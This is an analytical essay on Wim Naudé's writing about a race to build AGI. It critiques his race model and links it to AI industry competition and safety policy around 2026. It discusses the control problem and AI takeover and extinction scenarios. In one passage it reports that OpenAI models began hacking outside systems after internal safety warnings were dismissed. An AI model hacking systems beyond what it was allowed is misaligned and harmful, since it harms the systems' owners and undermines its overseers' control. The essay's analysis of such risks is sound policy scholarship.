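# Wim Naudé on the race to build artificial general intelligence and AI's near-term impact

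## What Naudé has written about AI since 2018

Wim Naudé is an economist who studies innovation and entrepreneurship. Since 2018 he has written about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economies and whether some future AI could threaten human survival. He and Nicola Dimitri, an economist at the University of Siena, argue that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can apply human-level intelligence to any kind of problem, would be dangerous and that governments should steer it. In his solo work, he has forecast that AI will not cause mass unemployment or explosive growth in the near future.

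Naudé writes about AI as part of a larger subject, economic stagnation. On his page at the Global Labor Organization, a network of economists, he describes a broad slowdown, in which fewer firms start up, firms trade less, and researchers find fewer new ideas for their effort, as "the great meta-problem of the 21st century". AI is a possible remedy. According to the OECD's profile page *Wim Naudé*, it could be an innovation in the method of innovation, a tool that makes new ideas easier to find. But that depends on its diffusion through firms and households, and Naudé thinks low benefits and high barriers slow diffusion. He tends to judge AI more by its effect on productivity figures than by what the systems can do in a demonstration.

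Naudé held posts at Maastricht University and the Maastricht School of Management when he and Dimitri presented their race model to general readers. By 2021, when he spoke at the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, he was a professor at Cork University Business School in Ireland and a visiting professor at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Daily Maverick's author page *Wim Naudé* also lists visiting and honorary posts in Johannesburg and Leiden, and a role as an AI expert for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy.

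### Basic terms

Naudé and Dimitri contrast AGI with narrow AI, which works in one domain. A program that plays chess superbly cannot use that skill to recommend a book. When they wrote their first paper, in 2018, every existing AI system was narrow by their definition.

The Singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and sharply accelerates progress, including economic growth. In the usual account, an AI that can improve its own design builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the Singularity by 2045.

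Two further terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The control problem, or alignment problem, is how to make a very capable AI do what its designers intend. Naudé and Dimitri illustrate it with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI with the goal of preventing all harm to humans might stop people from crossing the street because each crossing carries a small chance of injury. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds such an AI uses it for the common good. Solving the control problem does not solve the political problem, since a perfectly obedient AI could serve a dictator or a monopolist.

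An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse after hopes are disappointed. There was one in the 1970s and another in the 1980s.

### The main writings, 2018 to 2024

- Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, model a contest between teams trying to build AGI; the journal *AI & Society* carried the final version in 2020.
- Naudé (2019), in a working paper, surveys the "immediate and imagined" economic impacts of AI on jobs, inequality and productivity.
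- In July 2019 Naudé attacked exaggerated talk about AI in an article for The Conversation, which UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, republished.
- Naudé (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence: Neither Utopian nor Apocalyptic Impacts Soon*, sets out the forecast.
- Gries and Naudé (2022) model AI as a substitute for human abilities, where most economists treat it as a substitute for particular tasks.
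- Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the Singularity and extinction risk.
- Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an alien AI could destroy humanity.
- Almeida, Naudé and Neves Sequeira (2024) simulate AI's effect on the discovery of ideas; Naudé summarises the work in the OECD's *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?* and answers that it probably will not.
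- Naudé, Gries and Dimitri's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Cambridge University Press book, gathers these themes, with one chapter on AI arms races and another on the long-run future.

### A dangerous race for a distant technology

Naudé sounds alarmed in the race paper and unimpressed in the forecast. He and Dimitri express both views in *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, a column for general readers. They call AGI a "still far-off dream" but write that an AGI at odds with human welfare "could destroy humanity".

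The two views are compatible because the warning is conditional. If AGI can be built, whoever builds it first gains a world-dominating technology. That prize tempts firms and governments to race, and those that race cut corners on safety. This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Naudé and Dimitri think it prudent to assume that a race is already under way or about to start, because the gains would be immense and there may be only one chance to get the design right. They want governments to act early, chiefly by taxing AI and commissioning its development. The forecast covers a shorter period and the narrow AI that firms already had.

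Both claims depend on the belief that AGI is very hard to build. It is the reason the forecast puts the Singularity far off, and in the race paper it supports the one reassuring result, that only a few teams will ever compete. A reader who thinks AGI is easier to build than Naudé did therefore has reason to doubt both the forecast and that result.

Naudé's July 2019 article for UNU-MERIT also connects the two lines of work. He describes most discussion of AI as "hyperbole and hysteria". The hyperbole comes from technology evangelists and investors with something to sell, and the hysteria from figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In response, he points to the record on jobs. Researchers estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs could be automated within ten to 20 years, but six years later US unemployment was at a historic low. (This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimate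 covered another four to 14 years.) He attributes AI's small effect to slow diffusion, harder innovation, weak consumer demand and the lack of any AI built for general use. Unexpected progress might still bring a "robocalypse", he writes, but only from a different kind of AI, because he thinks machine learning finds correlations without explaining anything.

Naudé worries that the debate about AI might itself do harm. Governments were rushing out national AI strategies, and international organisations were holding conferences and publishing flagship reports. He writes that such an "unhinged" debate "threatens both an AI arms race and stifling regulations". It could also make the public lose trust in AI research and bring on another AI winter, at a time when he thinks the world needs more innovation.

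Naudé does not explain how talk turns into an arms race, but the race paper suggests a mechanism. In that paper, a team decides whether to compete based on how it sees its own technology, its costs and its rivals' efforts. Governments that believe the winner will take everything may therefore race even if they are wrong.

Even so, the article is awkward for Naudé, because by its standard his own race paper contributed to the hysteria about AI. He and Dimitri open the published paper with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI is probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on, and they cite Hawking's warning that AGI could be the worst mistake in history. In the article, Naudé quotes the same remark as a sales pitch and counts Hawking among the sources of the hysteria.

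### Naudé on extinction risk

Naudé's statements about extinction vary considerably from piece to piece. In 2018 he and Dimitri wrote that an AGI arms race would "even pose an existential threat to humanity" if it produced an unfriendly AGI, one that takes no account of human welfare. They also said clearly that the AI of the time posed no such threat.

Four years later, in November 2022, Naudé listed the Singularity and existential risk among the topics that economists neglect. He concluded that both were "still science fiction", but that this had not stopped philosophers from studying them and should not stop economists. He wanted economists to contribute so that the subject would not lose credibility through "the Pascalian fanaticism of longtermism". Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Pascalian fanaticism means letting a tiny probability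 of an astronomically large loss outweigh every other consideration, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

His strongest warning came two months later, in January 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a blog post published by the OECD, says that "AI may be the ultimate existential risk", that it is "not unrealistic to expect recursively self-improving AI to arrive soon", and that no solution to the control problem is in sight. The post recommends a form of the precautionary principle under which nobody develops AGI until it is proven safe, and suggests that worldwide regulation of computer hardware may be the only way to enforce this. The OECD lists the post among Naudé's publications, though he may not be its only author.

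In a February 2023 thought experiment about extraterrestrial AI, Naudé also appealed to precaution but gave the opposite advice. He reasons that if AI on Earth is likely to develop into a superintelligence, the same has probably happened elsewhere, so any advanced aliens we meet will be machines. He gives two reasons to fear them. One is that civilisations competing for finite resources have an incentive to colonise the galaxy before others do. The other is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, which holds that civilisations hide because none can be sure of another's intentions.

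Naudé sets out the Dark Forest as a simple game. Earth either broadcasts its existence or keeps silent. Aliens who pick up a broadcast can reply, stay quiet or strike first. If they strike, Earth is destroyed and the aliens gain, because they remove a possible future attacker. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. Earth then does best to keep silent. This result depends largely on the payoffs, since friendly contact is worth nothing in the game and Earth has no reason to take a risk for it.

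From this he concludes that humanity should speed up its own AI development as a precaution. Without an AGI it may eventually fall to an alien one, while with an AGI it has "at least a small probability of survival". Yet he also writes that the control problem is unsolved, and that building their own superintelligence might be what destroys all technological civilisations. One estimate he cites puts an encounter with an expanding alien civilisation about 500 million years away. With a threat that remote, delaying AGI by a few decades to work on the control problem would do very little harm, but Naudé does not consider this trade-off. He does grant that his starting assumptions may be wrong. He writes that they rest on "our current best speculations" and "not on science fiction", though three months earlier he had called existential risk from AI science fiction.

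Naudé repeated the alien argument in the newspaper Daily Maverick in January 2024, in *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much*. He used it against the "AI doomsters" who wanted to halt AI research after a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Halting AI "may be a grave mistake", he wrote, because it could leave humanity defenceless. He still treated AGI as powerful enough to determine whether humanity survives.

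Naudé's tone had changed by September 2024, when he gave a keynote address in Johannesburg, published as *What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School* (Naudé, 2024). He defined "AI Doomerism" as the belief that AI poses an imminent existential threat, and attributed it largely to think-tanks that promote longtermism and that technology billionaires, among others, had funded "to elevate the importance of AI". His main example was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The race paper draws heavily on work from that institute, which was Bostrom's, including the control problem, the political problem, and the earlier model of an AI race that Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman and that Naudé and Dimitri set out to extend. An idea's source of funding is also poor evidence of whether the idea is true. Naudé ends the keynote by describing AI as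 a product that "does not pose an existential threat", but gives no separate argument for this claim.

Two months later Gries, Naudé and Dimitri (2024) went further in *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a post of 29 November introducing their book. They wrote that most of its chapters use economic models, and that these show AI "will neither take all our jobs nor lead to the extinction of humanity". It is hard to see how such models could show the second part. A model of growth or investment can trace AI's effects on output and wages, but whether an AGI would do what its designers intend is a different kind of question, and the race model starts from the danger of an unfriendly AGI. Earlier in the post they ask whether a future AGI will destroy humanity or, "perhaps more likely, be misused by humanity", and say that economists have been relatively silent on the matter.

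### A change of mind or of emphasis

Most of this change is in emphasis. Naudé held from the start that existing AI was harmless in this respect and that an AGI might not be, and he emphasized whichever view suited the occasion. In 2018 he could already have written the keynote's line about AI as a product. The November post is harder to reconcile with the race paper, because it makes an unconditional claim about what AI will do. To reconcile them, he would need to add that AGI will never arrive or that it will be safe when it does. He gives no support for the second claim and some for the first. In the keynote, he argues that AI is running short of energy, data and paying customers, but those are reasons to expect AGI later rather than never.

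Naudé's advice on whether AI development should continue did change. Eight months after warning that a halt could be a grave mistake, he ended the keynote with another writer's suggestion that it may be best to bid AI "a quick farewell", this time because of its energy use and its role in war. By late November, Gries and colleagues worried that "unrealistic anxiety about AGI" might cause AI progress to be "regulated to a standstill". Naudé does not explain these changes. The November 2024 post is the latest statement found from him on extinction risk, and the lack of a later one is not evidence that he has changed his view.

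## The model of a race to build AGI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how a race can make every team less careful, and that more teams usually make it more dangerous. It left open how a government could change who competes and how much they spend. Naudé and Dimitri accept its findings and built their race model to answer that question.

### Trading safety for speed

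In the earlier model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

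Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. The three think this is close to the real situation, since nobody knows how hard AI is to build. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(e × n), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if that number is negative. With μ and e both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity e lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

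Information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's capability, the risks of 50% and 80% rise to about 67% and 83%, because a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams also increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

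### Who enters the race

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. To explain it, Naudé and Dimitri treat the race as an all-pay contest, a competition in which every entrant bears its costs, whether it wins or loses. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Team i, facing a rival j, wins with probability

pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is what team i invests in research and development (R&D) and xⱼ is what its rival invests. The highest chance of success that the team's technology and knowledge allow, however much it spends, is aᵢ. The difficulty of the research is bᵢ. If bᵢ is above zero, the team's chance of success stays below aᵢ, even without a rival. The two teams' chances usually add up to less than 1, so both may fail to build AGI.

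Each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money. If each unit of investment costs cᵢ, the team's expected profit is pᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. This is zero or more when aᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ) is at least cᵢ, which means that xᵢ can be at most aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ − xⱼ. More investment always raises the chance of winning, so the team spends right up to that limit. Its best response to its rival is therefore

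xᵢ = ρᵢ − xⱼ, where ρᵢ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ

or nothing at all if the rival already invests ρᵢ or more. Naudé and Dimitri call ρᵢ the competition coefficient. It combines a team's ability, its costs and the technical difficulty it faces.

Suppose, for example, that b = 1 and c = 0.1 for both teams, with a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.4. The coefficients are then ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 3. Team 2 can break even only if the two teams' total investment is at most 3, while team 1 can do so up to a total of 4. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, team 1 invests 4 and team 2 stays out. Team 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4, which exactly covers its cost of 0.1 × 4.

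Likewise, with any number of teams, only those with the highest coefficient enter. Naudé and Dimitri draw the reassuring conclusion from this that few teams will ever compete. As evidence, they cite the dominance of Amazon, IBM and Google in US patent applications for machine learning, and they count about half a dozen serious contenders.

But the equations predict that only one team competes unless several are exactly tied, which is a poor match for half a dozen contenders. The result also doesn't depend on AGI being hard, although Naudé and Dimitri present it as if it does. If b is 0.1 instead of 1, the coefficients are 4.9 and 3.9, and team 1 still competes alone. When the difficulty is the same for every team, b only determines whether any team enters.

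The weaker team stays out because the leader is willing to spend until it has no profit left. Naudé and Dimitri show this in Proposition 2, where the stronger team maximises its expected profit and the weaker one still maximises its chance of winning. The leader's best response becomes x₁ = √((a₁/c₁)(b₁ + x₂)) − (b₁ + x₂), a smaller investment than before, so the rival can now afford to enter. In the example, team 1 invests 0.8 and team 2 invests 2.2. The weaker team is then more likely to win, with a probability of 0.22 against 0.10.

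They do not analyse the case in which both teams maximise profit, an ordinary assumption about firms. With the same numbers, both teams enter in that case too, and their chances are about 0.20 and 0.10, so the finding that few teams will compete is much less general than it sounds. One sentence in the paper's literature section wrongly states that more teams enter when the leader maximises its chance of winning, which contradicts both Proposition 2 and the paper's conclusion.

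### Changing the reward

Naudé and Dimitri next add an intermediate prize for advanced AI that falls short of the dominant AGI. The prize is worth α, between 0 and 1, and a team wins this prize alone with probability dᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ). They set d at least as high as a because the lesser system is easier to build. The same R&D serves both goals, so the prize affects a team's budget as if a had risen to a + αd.

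If the prize is worth 0.2 and d is 0.5 for both teams, team 1's coefficient rises from 4 to 5 and team 2's from 3 to 4. Team 1 still competes alone, but it now invests 5, and the chance of AGI rises from 0.4 to about 0.417 (0.5 × 5/6).

The paper's Equation 16 gives 0.5 for this chance because it omits a factor of a/(a + αd). Equation 12 implies 0.417, whereas 0.5 is the expected value of both prizes together. The direction of the result still holds, since a higher coefficient always means more investment and a better chance of AGI. With d at least as high as a, the dominant AGI is never likelier than the intermediate result, contrary to a smaller claim by Naudé and Dimitri.

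A tax has the opposite effect. If the government takes a share t of the winner's reward, a falls to (1 − t)a. A 50% tax on both teams lowers the coefficients to 1.5 and 1, so team 1 invests 1.5 and the chance of AGI drops to 0.3. Team 2 gives up at a tax of 75% and team 1 at 80%.

| Case | Team 1 invests | Team 2 invests | Chance that someone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
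| Team 1 maximises profit | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Both teams maximise profit | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Intermediate prize worth 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 50% tax on both teams | 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 50% tax on team 1 only | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Tax of 80% or more on both teams | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Four policies

Naudé and Dimitri consider a ban on AGI research infeasible. They propose intermediate prizes, public procurement, a tax that is higher for less friendly AGI, and patent reform.

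A government could offer intermediate prizes for advanced AI systems that are not AGI. Naudé and Dimitri expect these prizes to raise the investment needed to compete, so that fewer teams can afford to race and those that remain do better work.

A better argument for such prizes comes from the earlier model, in which teams take fewer risks when losing is less bad for them. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply that model to a pledge by AI developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits. If two teams pledge half the prize to causes that both value as much as winning, enmity halves and the 50% risk of disaster calculated above falls to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which teams deploy early even when they expect to end up worse off, and sharing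 enough of the prize removes the pressure to do so.

But these schemes take money from the winner and share it with others. The intermediate prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model is extra money, and the losers get none of it because only the leader is still in the race to collect it.

Governments could use public procurement to commission AI that does not exist yet and write safety conditions into the contract. Naudé and Dimitri see this as the practical way to offer an intermediate prize. They take their examples of conditions from the philosopher David Chalmers. Some concern the AI itself, such as limited autonomy or no goals of its own, and others concern its relation to people, such as favouring AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. Governments could also buy complementary inventions, including technologies that enhance human intelligence.

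The strongest argument for procurement is that one successful AGI project could serve the whole world, so rival projects add danger but little benefit. A coalition such as the European Union could run a single project. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that this would essentially nationalise AGI.

Naudé and Dimitri (2021), in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, make a more modest case for public procurement, limited to narrow AI. They point out that companies can ignore ethical guidelines without penalty, while a public contract pays them to comply and creates records that an auditor can check. The limit makes sense, because a government contract is a strong incentive for a firm that sells software to hospitals but not for one that expects to dominate the world. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*,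 a chapter of their book, return to procurement as a way to reward ethical AI.

In their column for general readers, Naudé and Dimitri also want procurement to make AI development more transparent. In the race paper, however, they cite the finding that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Transparency might therefore help if labs share the research itself, but do harm if it only tells them how close their rivals are. Gan adds that in practice labs publish late and keep some of their work private.

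Naudé and Dimitri propose a tax that rises as the AGI's friendliness falls. The rate is t = 1 − f, where f is the government's rating of the AGI's friendliness, from 0 to 1. The tax is most useful for choosing between teams. If the government rates team 1's AGI at 0.5 and team 2's at 1, team 1 faces a 50% tax and drops out, and team 2 replaces it, investing 3 with a 0.3 chance of success. Any tax above 20% on team 1 alone would have the same effect. A government could thus replace a careless leader with a careful runner-up, though the chance of getting AGI at all would be somewhat lower.

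However, the tax has the same effect if team 2 escapes it for a bad reason, for instance because it works in another country. In the journal version of the paper, Naudé and Dimitri grant that such a tax would ultimately need global coordination, though they think this is not yet urgent because a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. The government must also rate an AGI before anyone has built one, or the threat of a high tax won't influence the teams' decisions. And the tax is due only once the winner already holds a world-dominating technology. Bova and colleagues note that, under their own scheme too, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge.

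An AGI could make inventions of its own, so the firm that owned the first AGI might also own the patents on much of what was invented afterwards. Patent reform that limited such patents would reduce the winner's reward in advance, without requiring anyone to rate an AGI's friendliness or collect a tax. Naudé and Dimitri write that patent protection will increase the number of competing teams, but they leave the modelling to future research. In their existing model, a larger reward raises investment without adding teams. If AGI is worth 2 instead of 1, the coefficients become 9 and 7, and team 1 still competes alone.

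### Safety conclusions without a safety variable

The model's main weakness is that it has no variable for safety. A team decides how much to invest but not how careful to be, and it cannot change the friendliness rating. The paper discusses safety at length, so Bova and colleagues were unfair to write that Naudé and Dimitri "do not discuss safety", but the criticism is true of the equations. The equations can show how a policy changes the number of teams, their spending and the chance of AGI, but not whether the AGI would be any safer. Naudé and Dimitri borrow that conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues.

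Taken together, the two models also imply that the race is already safe before any government steps in, which Naudé and Dimitri do not believe. Teams in the earlier model cut corners because they fear losing to a rival, but the leader in the later model usually has no active rival and so, by the earlier model's logic, no reason to cut corners.

The tax and the intermediate prize they recommend also weaken each other. They note that a tax is equivalent to an intermediate prize with a negative value. In the example, the prize worth 0.2 has the same effect on investment as a 20% subsidy for AGI. Adding a 20% tax on AGI cancels that effect exactly, so team 1 invests 4 again and the chance of AGI returns to 0.4. Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless expect taxes and procurement together to lower the reward for AGI, which the tax does, and to raise the R&D needed to compete, which the prize does.

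One could defend the combination as a way to draw researchers away from AGI and towards safer systems. I think that is the most sensible reading of the policy, but it only works if teams can choose between the two goals, and in this model every unit of R&D serves both.

In the 2018 abstract, Naudé and Dimitri also wrote that an intermediate prize would "raise quality of research". The model measures only spending, not quality, and the journal abstract omits the phrase. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) returned to the idea in their book, promising in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* to show how a government can steer a race towards a better-quality AGI.

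Gan includes the missing danger explicitly, and the results favour the tax over the prize. In Gan's main scenario, three labs compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% if a common rule limits how much computing power each lab uses to make its models more capable. Removing the contest for leadership closes more than 90% of that gap, or 69% in a less dangerous scenario, though the share is smaller if each lab is first made to bear the full risk it creates. Raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% helps much less, leaving the probability at 53.6%. These figures rest on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real risk, but they suggest that Naudé and Dimitri were right to target the winner's reward and that a prize that adds to it is a mistake.

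## The race between AI companies since 2022

In 2018 Naudé and Dimitri thought it prudent to assume that a race for AGI was under way or about to start. Companies have raced in public since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes it possible to compare the industry of late 2026 with what the two economists expected.

### The number of contenders

Naudé and Dimitri counted "half a dozen or so" teams that could seriously compete for AGI. A strict count in late 2026 gives the same number. Five US companies with leading models of their own, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported. (Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips, was the sixth signatory.)

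The Chinese startup Moonshot also belongs in this group. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's new model 55 points in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each had 53.

A looser count puts about ten companies in the race. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) names the Chinese companies Xiaomi and DeepSeek among those whose models Moonshot overtook. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of GLM 5.3, and Amazon also build large models.

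These companies are months behind the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long such models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at about four months.

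Naudé and Dimitri were right about the number of serious contenders but wrong about which companies most of them would be. Of the three leaders in the patent data they cited, Amazon, IBM and Google, only Google is now at the front, and IBM is no longer a serious contender. The patent ranking omitted OpenAI, which already existed, as well as Anthropic and Moonshot, which had not yet been founded. In a footnote, they conceded that the data left out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba, but the Chinese company now closest to the front is a startup. A government that had used the ranking to decide which companies to tax or commission would have missed the two that later led the market.

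### Income before AGI

In the main version of the race model, the winner gets everything and the losers get nothing. So far, several companies have earned a great deal, though none has won the race. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company had also reported two profitable quarters in a row.

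Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the shares briefly fell below the offer price but stood at $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. OpenAI postponed its own offering, but in September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

None of this refutes the winner-takes-all assumption, which is about AGI, not the products that come before it. A three-month lead might still become permanent if AI takes over AI research and each model quickly builds a better one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research.

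Commercial income fits Naudé and Dimitri's idea of an intermediate prize, although they wanted governments to offer such prizes and this income comes from customers. In their model, the prize raises both investment and the chance of AGI. Anthropic's public offering and OpenAI's effort to raise $30 billion are consistent with that.

They are not proof, because investors may be paying for the hope of AGI as much as for income from today's products. Anthropic has spoken of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. Either way, a government prize on top of this income would be comparatively small and, according to the model, counterproductive.

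Open-weight models could shrink the intermediate prize. Cloutier and colleagues describe the worry that customers will switch to models that are nearly as good and cost far less, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled in late March. In the race model, a smaller prize means less investment. Cheap open models might therefore slow the leaders somewhat, as a tax would, but they also give many more people access to the technology.

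### Why several unequal companies invest at once

The race model's main result, that only one team invests unless several are exactly tied, does not fit half a dozen companies investing at once. Their test scores are close, but teams in the model are tied only if they match in both ability and costs, which is very unlikely for Google, Anthropic and Moonshot.

In Naudé and Dimitri's own variant, the leader maximises profit and its rival maximises its chance of winning. This allows a second team to compete but not a third, because the strongest of the teams that maximise their chance of winning still drives out the others.

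If every team maximises profit, there is room for many. Suppose that six teams face the costs and difficulty of the earlier example (c = 0.1 and b = 1), and that their highest possible chances of success run from 0.50 down to 0.40 in steps of 0.02. Each team then invests

xᵢ = S(1 − cS/aᵢ)

where S is b plus the investment of all six teams. The solution is S ≈ 3.92, and all six invest, from about 0.85 for the strongest to 0.08 for the weakest. Under the main assumption, the strongest would invest 4 and the other five nothing.

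It is not clear that AI companies behave this way. Anthropic's two profitable quarters are weak evidence that it does not, since a company that spent up to its limit would not expect a profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Large intermediate rewards could also explain why so many companies are competing, but not as Naudé and Dimitri model them. In their model, a stronger rival reduces a team's chance of winning the intermediate prize just as it reduces its chance of reaching AGI, so the weaker team still stays out. In reality, some income does not depend on the race. Google and Meta, for example, sell advertising whether or not they have the best AI.

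If each team in the earlier two-team example also has a steady income of 0.1, a tenth of the value of AGI, and spends whatever it can afford, team 1 invests about 3.6 and team 2 about 2.4. Total investment is nearly 50% higher than without the income, but the chance that someone builds AGI stays at about 0.39 because the weaker team now does much of the spending.

Both explanations undermine the most comforting part of Naudé and Dimitri's race paper, their view that the small number of teams made the control problem less difficult. If weaker teams can stay in the race, the leader always has a competitor close behind.

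### Safety commitments under competition

AI companies are now close to the more dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which every team knows how capable its rivals are. Outside testers publish scores within days of a release, and in October only five points separated four leading companies. The companies know less about one another's unreleased models, so some of the uncertainty that makes teams more careful remains.

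Many people inside the companies think rivalry makes caution harder. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, write that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

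Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. One reading is that Anthropic considers two or three months prudent but will wait only two weeks while its rivals don't have to wait. But Amodei calls the voluntary measures "first steps", so the company may lengthen the wait later.

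The evidence about OpenAI is more worrying but harder to interpret. Basu cites a New York Times report from September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fear of falling behind competitors is a plausible motive, but outsiders could not distinguish it from ordinary carelessness.

AI companies have still shown some restraint despite the competition. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. They also relay a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would delay its public offering until it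 could "make confident safety decisions".

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he agrees that a competitive "race to the bottom" is also "very real". Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the race to the top, because nobody in it chooses an employer or a supplier for being careful. If that effect is strong, the model overstates the danger.

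### Proposals to slow or coordinate the race

Naudé and Dimitri thought a ban on AGI research was infeasible, and most of those now calling for restraint agree. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed a moratorium (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He warned about China and said that safety was the companies' responsibility.

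Their view that the need for global coordination was "perhaps not acute" has held up less well. They argued this because a handful of countries did most of the advanced research. That concentration makes an agreement easier to reach but no less necessary, since two countries are enough for a race. Politicians in Washington now cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the release of the employees' statement on 28 July, with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

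The race model helps explain why they do not just ask their employers to slow down. In the earlier example, when the leader drops out, the runner-up takes its place, and the chance that someone builds AGI falls only from 0.40 to 0.30. The same reasoning applies between countries, so a law in one country may achieve little.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further than the employees' statement. He wants US legislation that requires risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also impose the 60- to 90-day wait and let the government block the training or release of a model. In September he had also called for coordination with China on safety, while keeping US export controls.

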